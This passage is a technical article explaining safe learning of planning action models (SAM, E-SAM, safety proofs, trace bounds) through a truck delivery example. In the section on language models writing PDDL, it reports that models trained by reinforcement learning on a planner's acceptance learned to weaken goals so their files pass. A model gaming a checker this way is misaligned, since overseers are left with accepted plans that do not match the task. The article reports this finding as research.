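# Safe action model learning and guarantees for plans built on learned models

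## What a learned action model is and when it counts as safe

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. A planner, the software that does this, needs an action model, which describes when an agent can take each action and what the action changes. People usually write the model by hand in a formal language such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). This is notoriously hard, and since the 1990s researchers have tried to learn action models from records of past executions instead.

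A plan that is correct according to a learned action model may still fail when an agent carries it out, because the model may be wrong. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, proposed safe action model learning to rule out such failures. The method builds a model from records of successful executions and permits an action only where the records prove that it will work. Every plan made with the model therefore runs as predicted, but some solvable problems go unsolved.

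### One truck, one package, three locations

A small delivery domain can illustrate all the parts. It has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck can drive between any two locations, pick up the package and put it down.

A fluent is a fact that can be true or false. This domain has seven fluents: three for the truck being at A, B or C, three for the package being at A, B or C, and one for the package being on the truck. A literal is a fluent or its negation. A state assigns true or false to every fluent, so each state here consists of seven literals. "Truck at A, package at B" is shorthand for the state in which those two fluents are true and the other five are false.

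An action has preconditions, the literals that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, the literals that it makes true. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give the following model for the domain, with x and y standing for any two different locations:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move(x, y) | truck at x | truck at y; truck not at x |
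| load(x) | truck at x; package at x | package on truck; package not at x |
| unload(x) | truck at x; package on truck | package at x; package not on truck |

An action changes only what its effects mention. For example, loading the package does not move the truck, because the effects of load do not mention the truck's location. This setting is classical planning, the simplest kind, in which each action has one certain outcome and the planner knows the whole starting state.

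A planning problem consists of a starting state and a goal, which is a set of literals. A plan is a sequence of actions that solves it: each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. The shortest plan has four steps: move(A, B), load(B), move(B, C), unload(C). The record of its execution is a trace, which alternates states and actions:

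truck A, package B → move(A, B) → truck B, package B → load(B) → truck B, package on truck → move(B, C) → truck C, package on truck → unload(C) → truck C, package C

One step of a trace, with the state before the action, the action, and the state after it, is a transition. The trace above has four. (Papers in the field often write "trajectory" for trace and "action triplet" for transition.)

The learner gets traces like this one but not the table, which is the true model that the world follows. The learner has to produce a substitute for that model.

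### The definition, and why plans are sound

Call the learned model L and the true model T. L is safe if the following holds for every state s and every action a:

If L permits a in s, then T permits a in s, and a leads from s to the same next state under L and under T.

In symbols, with pre(a) for the preconditions of a and a(s) for the state that results from taking a in s:

pre_L(a) ⊆ s implies pre_T(a) ⊆ s and a_L(s) = a_T(s)

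The clause about the next state matters as much as the one about permission. A learned model could have the right precondition for move but lack the effect "truck not at x". In any state where this model permits a drive, the drive is possible. But after move(A, B), the predicted state has the truck at both A and B, so the model then permits loading at A, which the truck has left.

A plan is sound if an agent can execute it in the true model and it reaches the goal. Safe models yield only sound plans, which can be proved by induction over the steps. Suppose a planner using a safe model L finds the plan a₁, …, aₙ from the starting state s₀, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the states that L predicts. The induction shows that executing the plan in the true model produces exactly these states.

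- Before the first step the claim holds, because execution starts in s₀.
- Suppose it holds after i − 1 steps, so that the world is in sᵢ₋₁. The planner placed aᵢ at this point, so L permits aᵢ in sᵢ₋₁. Since L is safe, T permits it there too, and the step does not fail. It also leads to the same state under both models, so the world is now in sᵢ.
- After n steps the world is therefore in sₙ. The planner checked that the goal holds in sₙ, so the plan has reached it.

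The argument holds however the planner searches, so Stern and Juba can give the learned model to any off-the-shelf classical planner. It also holds for plans of any length, because there is no error to accumulate from step to step. By comparison, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step would become unreliable over a few hundred steps. The argument does assume that the starting state is correct and that the world follows some model of this form.

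The definition is slightly stricter than soundness requires. Seven fluents allow 128 combinations of true and false, but only 12 are physically possible (three positions for the truck, four for the package), and no action in the table leads from those 12 to any of the others. A learned model could violate the definition only in impossible states and still produce only sound plans from every possible starting state.

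Terminology varies between papers. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses "sound" for models as well as plans, and defines a sound model as one whose traces are all traces of the true model. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives "safe" a more ordinary sense, in which a safe plan must work and trigger no more than a set number of dangers. A safe action model does not limit dangers in this way, so a plan made with it can run exactly as predicted and still do damage.

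### Why fitting the records is not enough

The obvious test for a learned model is whether it is consistent with the traces, meaning that it contradicts none of the observed transitions. For each transition, every precondition of the action must have held in the state before, every effect must have held in the state after, and every literal that became true must be among the effects. The true model always meets these conditions, but many other models do too.

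Juba and colleagues give the simplest case, a model in which all the effects are right and no action has any preconditions. It meets the first condition trivially because there are no preconditions to violate, and it meets the other two because its effects match the true model's. It fits every successful trace that anyone could collect, but it also permits loading the package at B while the truck is at A.

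The records contain only successful actions, so the true preconditions held every time. Only a failed attempt could show that the learned model is missing a precondition, so adding successful traces does not help.

Seven literals held before the one transition in which the truck loads the package at B. Assuming the effects are right, any subset of the seven can serve as the preconditions of load(B) without contradicting the transition, which makes 128 consistent versions of this action. Only the 32 that include both true preconditions are safe. We can't identify those 32 from the transition alone, so the only choice certain to be safe is the set of all seven literals, which is what Stern and Juba's method uses.

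### How a planner finds the error

An unsafe model's errors are harder to tolerate because planning tends to lead to them more often than chance would. A planner searches for a way to the goal, often the shortest one, and a missing precondition lets it leave out the actions needed to satisfy that precondition.

Go back to the problem with the truck at A, the package at B and the goal of having the package at C. Now drop one precondition, "truck at x", from load and from unload, and leave everything else alone. The true four-step plan still works in this faulty model. But so does a plan with two steps:

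1. load(B). The faulty model asks only that the package be at B, which it is. The predicted state has the package on the truck, with the truck still at A.
2. unload(C). The faulty model asks only that the package be on the truck. The predicted state has the package at C, and the goal holds.

No single action reaches the goal, so a search for the shortest plan will return these two steps. In the true model the plan fails immediately, because the truck is at A and the package is at B.

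The faulty model scores well on the usual comparison with the true model. It has nine of the true model's eleven entries (five preconditions and six effects) and no false ones. But a shortest-plan search using the faulty model returns a failing plan for each of the 18 problems in this domain in which the package must get from one location to another. In 12 of them, the plan fails at the first step. In the other six, the truck starts at the package's location, so the load succeeds but the unload fails, leaving the package on a truck that never moved.

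By contrast, a precondition that the true action does not have may make the planner miss a good plan or use a longer one, but it never makes the planner produce a plan that fails. This is why it is safer to err towards too many preconditions than too few.

### Learners without the guarantee

The best-known earlier learners, ARMS, LOCM and FAMA, aim for models that explain the traces and do not err on the side of safety. Juba and colleagues point out that plans made with such models may be unsound. *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia) gives a "soundness" theorem for FAMA, but it shows that the learned model is consistent with the traces, not that plans made with the model are sound.

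The same gap has reappeared with language models. In a common method, a language model writes the PDDL from a plain English description, a planner runs on the result, and the files go back to the language model for repair until the planner finds a plan. The planner's acceptance rules out syntax errors and unreachable goals. But the planner checks the plan against the PDDL model, which may itself be wrong, so it would accept the two-step plan above.

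*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) measured how often this happens by running the finished plans in simulators that the language model could not access. The system writes both the action model and the problem (the starting state and the goal). It can consult a planner, and it can ask a second language-model agent whether the plan makes sense given the English description. With the best of six language models, the planner accepted the final files for 104 of 106 test problems from four domains, but nine of the 104 plans failed in the simulator. Without the agent that reviews the plan, 28 of 101 accepted cases failed. A smaller language model, Gemma 4 31b, had 31 failures among 96 accepted cases even with that agent.

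These counts are rough. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration once, and some of the failures may come from a wrong starting state or goal instead of a wrong action model. The step that translates plans into the simulator's format also spoils about 2% of correct plans, so perhaps two of the nine failures have nothing to do with the PDDL. That is not enough to explain the jump from nine to 28.

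*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared planner-accepted files with a reference version of the task. When GPT-4o revised its own files using the planner's feedback, 20.8% of the accepted files no longer matched the task. When the researchers instead trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the planner's verdict alone, the share was 35.7%, and the most common fault was a weakened goal. This is a second way of exploiting an error, because training rewards the language model for adding flaws, whereas in the truck example the planner finds a flaw that happens to be in the model. The researchers' own method, which adds a learned judge and a repair role, reduced the share to 6.4%, but it does not guarantee that an accepted file matches the task.

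### The price, and who would pay it

Planning with a safe model is sound, but it is incomplete because the model may exclude actions that would in fact work. In the trace above, the truck drove from A to B while the package was at B. The trace doesn't prove that the truck can make the same drive when the package is somewhere else, so a safe model rules it out, and a planner will fail to find plans for some obviously solvable problems. Each further trace of this drive with the package in a new place loosens the restriction, which disappears once the learner has also seen the drive with the package at A, at C and on the truck. A learner with no traces returns a model with no actions, which is safe but solves only problems whose goal already holds in the starting state.

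Stern and Juba proposed this trade for settings in which a failed execution has serious consequences, or in which the agent cannot make a new plan after a failure. Their example is a team of nano-bots that must identify a target inside a human body and deliver a drug, but that has too little computing power to replan. Such an agent cannot learn by trial and error, because any trial might fail. It has to rely on records that someone else produced, such as a human operator who controlled the agent by hand.

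The example doesn't quite fit the method, which in its basic form also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the traces record every state in full. Neither assumption holds for a human body. Juba and colleagues say the assumptions are reasonable in video games and in warehouses with reliable sensors. A failed step in a warehouse often causes only a delay and some replanning, so the settings that best fit the assumptions are not always the ones that most need the guarantee.

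## Learning fixed actions from successful traces

A ground action is an action applied to particular objects, as in move(A, B). The truck domain has 12 ground actions: six drives, three loads and three unloads. Stern and Juba's procedure learns each of them separately, so it does not use a record of move(A, B) to learn about move(B, C). This wastes data, but it keeps the rules and the safety proof short.

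### The procedure

The learner cuts the traces into transitions and groups them by action. Each transition has a pre-state, which is the state before the action, and a post-state, which is the state after it. For each action, the learner then does the following:

1. Start with every literal as a precondition and with no effects.
2. For each recorded transition, delete from the preconditions every literal that is false in the pre-state.
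3. For each recorded transition, add to the effects every literal that is false in the pre-state and true in the post-state.

The action load(B) starts with all seven fluents and their negations as its 14 preconditions. No state can satisfy both a fluent and its negation, so the action is unusable until it appears in a trace. In the four-step delivery trace, the truck loads the package at B once. The learner deletes the seven literals that were false just before the load, which leaves "truck at B", "package at B" and the negations of the other five fluents. Two literals became true after the load, "package on truck" and "package not at B", so the learner adds them as effects.

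The learner needs only one pass through the data, in any order, and doesn't need to know the operator's goals. Each new transition can only remove preconditions and add effects, so the model allows actions in more states as data come in. Once it matches the true model, it stops changing. FAMA, by contrast, runs an automated planner to find a model that fits the traces, which can take exponential time.

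### What the traces leave open

The traces narrow down an action's true preconditions and effects but usually don't determine them. Stern and Juba express this as a pair of bounds. Let (s, a, s′) range over the recorded transitions of an action a. Then:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

Here ⋂ s is the set of literals that held in every pre-state, ⋂ s′ is the set that held in every post-state, and ⋃ (s′ \ s) is the set that became true in at least one transition.

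These bounds follow from the conditions that every consistent model must meet. The lower bound on preconditions is empty because any literal that held every time the action was executed might have held by coincidence.

The conservative model uses the upper bound for preconditions and the lower bound for effects. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* describes a learner that tracks the whole range between the bounds. After one transition of load(B), the lower bound on effects has two literals and the upper bound has seven. The five undecided literals give 32 possible sets of effects. Combined with the 128 possible sets of preconditions, that makes 4,096 versions of load(B) that fit the transition.

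The five undecided effects are "truck at B", "truck not at A", "truck not at C", "package not at A" and "package not at C". All five are also learned preconditions, as undecided effects always are. An undecided effect held in every post-state but never became true, so it must already have held in every pre-state. The safety proof depends on this.

### Why the learned model is safe

Applicability is the easy part of the proof. The learned preconditions include all the true ones, so the action is applicable in any state that satisfies the learned preconditions.

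The predicted state needs more care, because the learned effects may be incomplete. Suppose the learned model permits a in some state s. The traces must then include a at least once. Now compare the predicted next state with the real one, fluent by fluent:

- Suppose the learned model has an effect on the fluent. The learner adds only changes that it has observed, so this is also a true effect, and the fluent gets the same value under both models.
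- Suppose neither model has an effect on the fluent. It then keeps the value it had in s under both models.
- Suppose the true model has an effect on the fluent, a literal l, that the learned model lacks. Since l is a true effect, it held after every recorded use of a. The learner never saw l become true, so l also held before every recorded use, and the learner never deleted it from the preconditions. The learned model permits a in s, so l must hold in s. The learned model therefore predicts that l will stay true. In the true model a makes l true, which it already was, so the prediction is correct.

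A missing effect does no harm because the learned model permits the action only where that effect would change nothing. This argument follows Juba and colleagues' version of the proof, which treats missing effects as a separate case. Stern and Juba's original proof doesn't distinguish them from fluents that the action doesn't change.

### Deleting preconditions by hand

A learned model will contain preconditions that look pointless, and readers may want to delete them. Deleting a precondition can break the guarantee even when the action does not need it.

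Suppose the truck has a door that the agent can open and shut, and that must be open for loading. Driving shuts the door automatically, but the operators who produced the traces always shut it themselves before driving. "Door shut" was therefore true before and after every recorded drive, so the learned model includes it as a precondition of move but not as an effect.

An engineer who knows that the truck can drive with its door open deletes the precondition that the door be shut. The edited model permits driving with the door open and predicts that the door will still be open on arrival. If the truck is at A with its door open and the package is at B, a planner will propose driving to B and loading the package. The drive succeeds but shuts the door, so the loading fails. With the precondition in place, the planner would have had to shut the door before driving and open it again at B, and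 that plan would have worked.

So deleting a precondition like this one is safe only if the action neither needs the literal nor makes it true. Blanket edits carry the same risk. For example, dropping all negative preconditions to shorten the model would repeat the engineer's mistake, because "door shut" is the negation of "door open".

### The truck example

Stern and Juba illustrate their method with the truck domain, but they describe its states with two variables instead of seven fluents. One variable gives the truck's location (A, B or C), and the other gives the package's (A, B, C or on the truck). A precondition or effect then assigns a value to one of the variables. Their first trace is the same four-step delivery as before. The model changes as follows when the learner gets a second trace:

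| Action | Preconditions after one trace | Preconditions after two traces | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| move(A, B) | truck at A; package at B | truck at A | truck at B |
| move(B, C) | truck at B; package on truck | truck at B | truck at C |
| load(B) | truck at B; package at B | the same | package on truck |
| unload(C) | truck at C; package on truck | the same | package at C |

After one trace, the model wrongly requires the package to be at B before the truck can drive there from A. If the truck and the package are both at A, a planner can't find a way to get the truck to B. The second trace removes the package from the preconditions of both drives, and a planner can then solve any task solvable with these four actions.

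Suppose the truck drives from A to B again, this time with the package at C. The package's location differs between the two pre-states, so the learner drops the condition on it. One extra trace is enough here only because a single variable represents the location. With seven fluents, "the package is not at A" and "the package is not on the truck" would be true in both pre-states, so the learner would keep both literals as preconditions.

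The variable form learns faster because it cannot express a precondition like "package not at A", which amounts to assuming that no action has such a precondition. If the truck could not leave A while a package was waiting there, the learned model would lack that precondition and be unsafe.

### No provably safe model permits more

Juba and colleagues proved that the conservative model is the least strict model that can be proved safe from the same traces, so every plan that works under another such model also works under this one.

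To see why, suppose another model permits an action a in a state s where the conservative model forbids it. Then some learned precondition l of a is false in s. Since l held in every recorded pre-state of a, it might be a real precondition. The conservative model is consistent with all the traces, so it could be the true model. If it is, a fails in s and the other model is unsafe, so nobody could prove from the traces that the other model is safe.

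Juba and colleagues state their theorem for any model that is "safe and consistent" with the traces. This can't be literally true, because the true model is both and usually permits more than the learned one. The theorem holds if "safe" means provably safe given the traces, which is how they state the result in their introduction.

A cleverer algorithm cannot learn a more permissive model from the same traces without giving up the guarantee. It would need more traces or extra knowledge about the domain.

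### Where the ideas came from

Stern and Juba credit the bounds to two earlier lines of work, one of which is Xuemei Wang's from 1994 and 1995. *Learning by Observation and Practice* (Wang, 1995) describes a learner that starts from experts' solution traces and then refines its actions by working through practice problems. In a process-planning domain, Wang found that the learned actions solved problems as effectively as actions human experts had written.

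In *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, Walsh and Littman (2008) studied how many interactions with the world a learner needs. They covered STRIPS, the standard formalism for actions with a list of preconditions and fixed effects, and an extension of it for web services. They showed that a learner cannot learn STRIPS actions efficiently from raw experience alone, because an action with many preconditions may work in only one of exponentially many combinations of facts, and a failed attempt doesn't show which fact was missing. Learning becomes efficient if the precondition lists are short or if a teacher provides solution traces on demand.

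Walsh and Littman's learner makes optimistic assumptions about what it doesn't yet know, so that failures expose its mistakes. Stern and Juba could not allow failures, so their learner makes pessimistic assumptions.

The rule for preconditions closely resembles the elimination algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 in *A Theory of the Learnable*, as Juba and colleagues note. Valiant's algorithm learns a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, from examples that satisfy it. It starts with every literal and deletes those that are false in some example. The result always includes all the required conditions, so it never accepts a bad case, though it may reject a good one.

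For an action, the examples are the recorded pre-states, and Valiant's one-sided error guarantees that the action is applicable whenever its learned preconditions hold. A similar analysis bounds how many traces are enough. But Valiant's algorithm only classifies states and doesn't predict the action's effects, so a planner also needs the argument about missing effects.

### Assumptions to check before use

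The proof relies on four assumptions about the traces and the world. Anyone who wants the guarantee should check them first:

- Full observation. The traces must give the value of every fluent in every state and identify every action correctly. If a log omits the package's location at some step and the learner treats the missing value as false, it may delete a true precondition.
- No noise. One misreading can delete a true precondition for good, and more data makes this more likely. If a sensor misreads a precondition 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that the learner will have deleted it after 100 uses of the action. Juba and colleagues believe that the method could handle random noise if all fluents had the same error rate or if the learner knew the rate for each one, but the model would then be safe only with high probability.
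- Deterministic effects. Suppose the package slips off during one load in ten. If the operators keep only the successful runs, the learned model will predict that loading always works.
- Conjunctive preconditions and fixed effects. Suppose the truck can drive if it has either petrol or a charged battery. If the traces include one drive on petrol with a flat battery and another on battery with an empty tank, the learner deletes both conditions. The model then permits a drive with neither. Effects that occur only under certain conditions also fall outside the basic method.

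The upper bound on effects provides a simple test of these assumptions. If a learned effect is missing from any recorded post-state of the same action, at least one assumption must be false. A log that included the slipped packages would fail the test, because "package on truck" would be missing after some loads. But the test would miss the problems in the petrol-and-battery traces and in a log with the failed loads removed.

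## Learning actions with parameters

Learning each ground action separately limits the model to the objects in the traces. Juba and colleagues give the example of the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks. A ground model learned with eight blocks has no actions that involve a ninth, so a planner can't use it on a problem with nine blocks, however many traces it was learned from.

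There are also too many ground actions to learn one at a time. One truck has 6 possible drives between 3 locations, 90 between 10, and 9,900 between 100. In general, the number of ground versions grows as n^k, where n is the number of objects and k is the number of parameters. Loading involves a package, a truck and a location, so a company with 100 packages, 10 trucks and 50 locations has 50,000 possible loads. With a ground learner, a plan can't use any of these loads until that exact load has appeared in a trace.

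People who write PDDL by hand avoid this problem by writing lifted actions, which have parameters in place of particular objects. The action move(t, x, y) covers every truck t and every pair of locations x and y. Juba and colleagues learn models in this form with an algorithm called SAM (Safe Action Model learning). The number of traces it needs depends on the size of the lifted model, not on the number of objects.

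### Parameter-bound literals

The preconditions and effects of a lifted action must refer to the action's parameters, not to specific objects such as truck1 or location A. A literal that does this, such as "t at x" in move(t, x, y), is called parameter-bound. Replacing t with truck1 and x with A turns it into the ground literal "truck1 at A".

SAM begins by listing every parameter-bound literal that an action could have. For an action A and a fluent F, the number of ways to fill F's slots with A's parameters is

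∏ arity(A, τ)^arity(F, τ)

The product is over the object types τ, and arity(A, τ) is the number of parameters of type τ in A (likewise for F). Move has one truck parameter and two location parameters, and the fluent for a truck's location has one slot of each type. That gives 1¹ × 2¹ = 2 possibilities, "t at x" and "t at y", or four literals with their negations. The action load(p, t, x), which puts package p on truck t at location x, has six literals: "t at x", "p at x", "p on t" and their negations. These counts don't depend on the number of locations in the problem.

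Move has no package parameter, so none of its four literals mentions a package. After one recorded drive, the ground learner's model required the package to be where it was during that drive. SAM excludes such preconditions from the start, which is a large part of why it learns faster. But, as with the two-variable version of the truck domain, its model is safe only if the real action has no such precondition.

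SAM also assumes that objects of the same type behave alike unless a fluent records the difference. Suppose a bridge can bear truck1 but not the heavier truck2, and no fluent records a truck's weight. After a trace showed truck1 crossing, SAM would permit truck2 to cross. A ground learner would forbid it until a trace showed truck2 crossing.

### The algorithm

For each lifted action that appears in the traces, SAM does the following:

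1. Start with every parameter-bound literal as a precondition and with no effects.
2. For each transition, fill in the remaining preconditions with the objects from the recorded action. Delete any precondition whose ground version is false in the pre-state.
3. For each transition, find the ground literals that are false in the pre-state and true in the post-state. In each one, replace every object with the parameter it fills, and add the result to the effects.

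These rules add a translation to the rules for ground actions. The deletion rule translates parameters to objects, and the effect rule translates objects back to parameters.

Suppose the traces contain a single drive, move(truck1, A, B). SAM checks the four literals as follows:

| Literal | Ground version | Before | After | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t at x | truck1 at A | true | false | remains a precondition |
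| t not at x | truck1 not at A | false | true | deleted as a precondition; added as an effect |
| t at y | truck1 at B | false | true | deleted as a precondition; added as an effect |
| t not at y | truck1 not at B | true | false | remains a precondition |

The learned effects match those of the true model. The learned preconditions include one that the true model lacks, "t not at y". This never blocks a drive, because a truck at x is never at another location y. One transition is therefore enough for SAM to learn to drive any truck between any two locations, including trucks and locations that appear in no trace.

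Load and unload can also each be learned from one transition, so the four-step delivery trace is enough to learn the whole domain. A ground learner would need at least 12 transitions, one for each ground action, and would have to start again for a second package. In tests on 12 domains from planning competitions, SAM needed at most two traces to recover the true model.

The running time is

O( Σ_A |T(A)| · Σ_F ∏ arity(A, τ)^arity(F, τ) )

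where |T(A)| is the number of recorded transitions of A. In other words, SAM checks each transition once for every way of filling each fluent with the action's parameters. The time is linear in the amount of data. It can grow exponentially with the number of slots in a fluent, but these numbers are usually small. An action with five parameters and a fluent with three slots, all of the same type, give 5³ = 125 combinations to check per transition. No action in the twelve competition domains has more than five parameters.

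### Why the lifted model is safe

With L for the learned model and T for the true one, the following holds for every lifted action A at every point in the run:

pre_T(A) ⊆ pre_L(A) and eff_L(A) ⊆ eff_T(A)

The learned preconditions always include all the true ones, and every learned effect is a true effect. This holds at the start, when L has every possible precondition and no effects. Step 2 deletes a literal only if the action worked while that literal was false, so it never deletes a true precondition. Step 3 adds a literal as an effect only if the action must have made it true.

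The formula in Juba and colleagues' proof is correct, but the text below it twice reverses the first inclusion, describing the learned preconditions as a subset of the true ones, which would allow an unsafe model. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) extends SAM to several agents and states the relation correctly.

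The rest of the proof, which deals with missing effects, works as it did for ground actions.

The proof also depends on the action names in the log. Juba (2024) points out in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that without these names, every transition could belong to a different action, so a safe learner could do little more than memorise the recorded transitions.

Wrong action names can be worse than missing ones. Suppose a log uses "move" for both road trips and ferry crossings, but only the crossings require a ticket. Some road trips happen without a ticket, so SAM deletes the ticket precondition, and the model then permits ferry crossings without a ticket. The opposite mistake, using two names for the same action, only slows learning.

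### When one object fills two parameters

Step 3 replaces each object with the parameter it fills, which is ambiguous if the object fills more than one. Juba and colleagues therefore assume injective binding, meaning that no object fills two parameters of the same action at once. Step 2 doesn't need this assumption, because each parameter stands for exactly one object.

They illustrate the problem with an abstract action A(x, y), whose parameters have the same type, and a fluent L. For example, the objects could be lamps, L(x) could mean that lamp x is lit, and A could be a command that takes two lamps. Someone runs A(o, o), naming the same lamp twice, and the lamp goes from off to lit.

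L(o) is clearly an effect of A(o, o), but the lifted action A(x, y) could have the effect L(x), L(y) or both. These three versions make different predictions only when x and y are different lamps. If o₁ and o₂ are both off, A(o₁, o₂) might light the first, the second or both. A model with both effects might predict that a lamp comes on when it stays off, and a model with only one might predict that a lamp stays off when it comes on.

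A safe model can permit A when one lamp fills both parameters, because the result is certain. For two different lamps, Juba and colleagues say that the model must forbid A unless both are already lit, in which case none of the possible effects would change anything. The first transition does not provide enough evidence for even this exception, because the lamp was off when A worked, so "x off" and "y off" might be preconditions. SAM considers negative preconditions, so it would keep both until another trace showed A working on lit lamps.

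Now suppose someone runs A(o₁, o₂) with o₁ lit and o₂ off, and nothing changes. Basic SAM learns no effects from this transition, but the transition rules out L(y) as an effect, because L(y) would have turned o₂ on. The first transition showed that at least one of L(x) and L(y) is an effect, so L(x) must be. The model can now permit A on two different lamps and predict that the first will be lit afterwards. It still requires the second lamp to be off, because that lamp was off in both transitions.

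### Extended SAM

Juba and colleagues automate this reasoning in Extended SAM, or E-SAM. It deletes preconditions in the same way as SAM, but it records what it knows about effects as a set of logical statements:

- When a literal becomes true, E-SAM adds a clause that lists every parameter-bound literal that could explain the change. The first lamp transition gives "L(x) is an effect or L(y) is an effect".
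- When a literal is false in a post-state, E-SAM rules out every parameter-bound literal that matches it. The second lamp transition gives "L(y) is not an effect".

E-SAM then simplifies the clauses by unit propagation, which removes any option that another statement rules out. If only one option is left in a clause, it must be an effect. In the lamp example, E-SAM removes L(y), which leaves L(x).

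Unit propagation is a fast, limited form of logical inference, but here it finds everything that follows from the traces, because the clauses list only possible effects and E-SAM rules effects out one at a time. This whole stage takes polynomial time.

Some clauses may still have several options at the end. The classical PDDL that ordinary planners read can't express that an action has one of two effects without saying which. E-SAM gets around this with proxy actions, which are restricted copies of an action whose results are certain. Each proxy deals with each unsettled clause in one of two ways:

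- It merges the parameters in the clause, so that one object fills them all. Every option then gives the same ground literal, which is a certain effect.
- It requires every literal in the clause to hold beforehand. None of the options would then change anything.

After only the first lamp transition, A has one unsettled clause and so two proxies. The first takes a single lamp x, stands for A(x, x), and lights the lamp. The second takes two lamps, requires both to be lit, and changes nothing. It also inherits the preconditions "x off" and "y off", so it is unusable until a trace shows A working on lit lamps. The planner treats proxies as ordinary actions, and a final step replaces each proxy in the plan with the original action.

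The resulting model is safe, and Juba and colleagues prove that, as with SAM, no model that is provably safe given the same traces permits more actions than E-SAM's.

### The cost of writing the model in PDDL

Each proxy merges parameters for some of the unsettled clauses and adds preconditions for the others. A lifted action with k unsettled clauses can therefore need up to 2ᵏ proxies, which is 1,024 for 10 clauses and more than a million for 20. If two clauses share a parameter, a proxy that merges both must put the same object in all their parameters, as Juba and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper.

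The exponential growth comes from writing the model in PDDL, not from learning it. The clauses are compact, and Juba and colleagues suggest giving them to a conformant planner, which searches for plans that work whichever possible effect is real.

A simpler solution is to leave out some of the proxies. Safety restricts only what a model permits, so removing an action from a safe model never makes the model unsafe. An engineer with 1,024 proxies can keep the handful that look useful, and every plan will still be sound, though the planner may fail to solve some problems that it could solve with the full set.

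Mordoch and colleagues' basic algorithm takes this approach to its limit. Its clauses are similar but arise because the log may not show which agent's action caused a change when two agents act at the same time. The algorithm removes any action that still has an unsettled effect, which keeps the running time polynomial. In the lamp example, this rule would remove A altogether after the first transition, even though the result of naming one lamp twice is certain.

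### Checking the assumption in a set of traces

Juba notes that injective binding holds automatically if no action has two parameters of the same type, so the first thing to check is the list of actions and their parameter types. Load and unload meet this condition, but move doesn't because it has two location parameters. Overlapping types, such as "vehicle" and "truck", should count as the same type here. SAM's users usually have this list already. For example, amlgym, a Python library for action model learning, takes it as input along with the traces.

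For the remaining actions, a short script can flag any action in the log that names the same object twice. Juba and colleagues say that most benchmark domains fit the assumption. They chose only domains that satisfy it for their twelve-domain test, so the results don't show how E-SAM performs when the assumption fails.

Even if no action in the log uses the same object for two parameters, a planner might later choose one that does. According to the table for move, move(truck1, A, A) would make truck1 both at A and not at A, and the outcome would depend on how the contradiction is resolved. SAM's version of move happens to rule this out, because its preconditions "t at x" and "t not at y" can't both hold when x and y are the same location. This is another reason to keep preconditions that look redundant. For other actions, an engineer can add a precondition that the two parameters differ.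 PDDL allows this, and adding a precondition to a safe model keeps it safe.

If the log does contain repeats, there are several ways to deal with them:

- Discard the transitions with repeated objects, and add the precondition that the parameters differ. This is simple but wastes data. It is important to discard these transitions completely and not to keep them for deleting preconditions. Suppose A lights its first lamp, but that lamp was already lit in every transition without a repeat. SAM then has "x lit" as a precondition and no effect on x. The transition A(o, o) with the lamp off would delete that precondition. If the learner ignored the transition's effect, the model would permit A with the first lamp off and wrongly predict that it stays off.
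- Rename the repeated uses as a separate action with one parameter, and run ordinary SAM. This is safe and fast, but the learner can't combine evidence from the two actions. From the two lamp transitions, it would learn that the one-lamp action lights its lamp, but not that A lights the first of two lamps.
- Use E-SAM, which does learn this from the same two transitions. Count the unsettled clauses before generating the PDDL. PyPI's *Safe Action Model Learner*, a Python package, includes ordinary SAM and a "lightweight" version of E-SAM.
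- Ask the operator for another demonstration. Running A on two different lamps that are both off would settle the clause immediately, because the post-state shows which lamps came on. The agent can't run this test itself without giving up the guarantee, because a safe model forbids A in exactly that situation.

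## How many traces are enough

A planner with a safe model never returns a plan that fails, but if the model was learned from too few traces, the planner may return no plan at all. Stern and Juba derived a number of traces that is always enough to make this rare, and Juba and colleagues derived a much smaller number for lifted actions.

No finite number of traces is certain to reveal the whole true model, because some action might never appear in them or might appear only in a narrow range of states. Both results therefore bound how often the learned model fails on problems like those that produced the traces.

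### Approximate completeness

Suppose that problems come at random from a fixed source, such as the orders that reach a delivery company. The source is a probability distribution D over problems, each paired with a trace that solves it. Without needing to know D, the learner gets m traces drawn independently from it, and the planner is then given new problems from the same distribution.

A learner is approximately complete if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model it returns fails on at most a fraction ε of the solvable problems. Here ε limits how often a new problem needs something the traces didn't cover, and δ limits the chance that the whole set of traces is unrepresentative. With both at 0.05, at least 95% of possible training sets lead to a model that solves at least 95% of new solvable problems. Models learned from the other training sets may solve far fewer.

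The term adapts "probably approximately correct", the name for the kind of learning guarantee that Valiant introduced. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

A model fails on a problem if no plan for the problem exists under that model. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) say that a model solves a problem if a complete planner, which always finds a plan if there is one, would solve the problem using that model.

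The safety guarantee doesn't depend on ε or δ, because its proof holds for every set of traces that meets the assumptions, including a single trace, a hand-picked set, or traces from quite different problems. An unlucky sample can still make the model too strict.

### The bound for lifted actions

Juba and colleagues proved that SAM is approximately complete if the number of traces m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ))

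Here S is the number of ways to fill the fluents' slots with the actions' parameters, added up over all fluents and actions. The same product that gives SAM's running time gives each entry in the sum. For the truck domain, the counts are as follows:

| Fluent | move(t, x, y) | load(p, t, x) | unload(p, t, x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| truck at location | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| package on truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
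| package at location | 0 | 1 | 1 |

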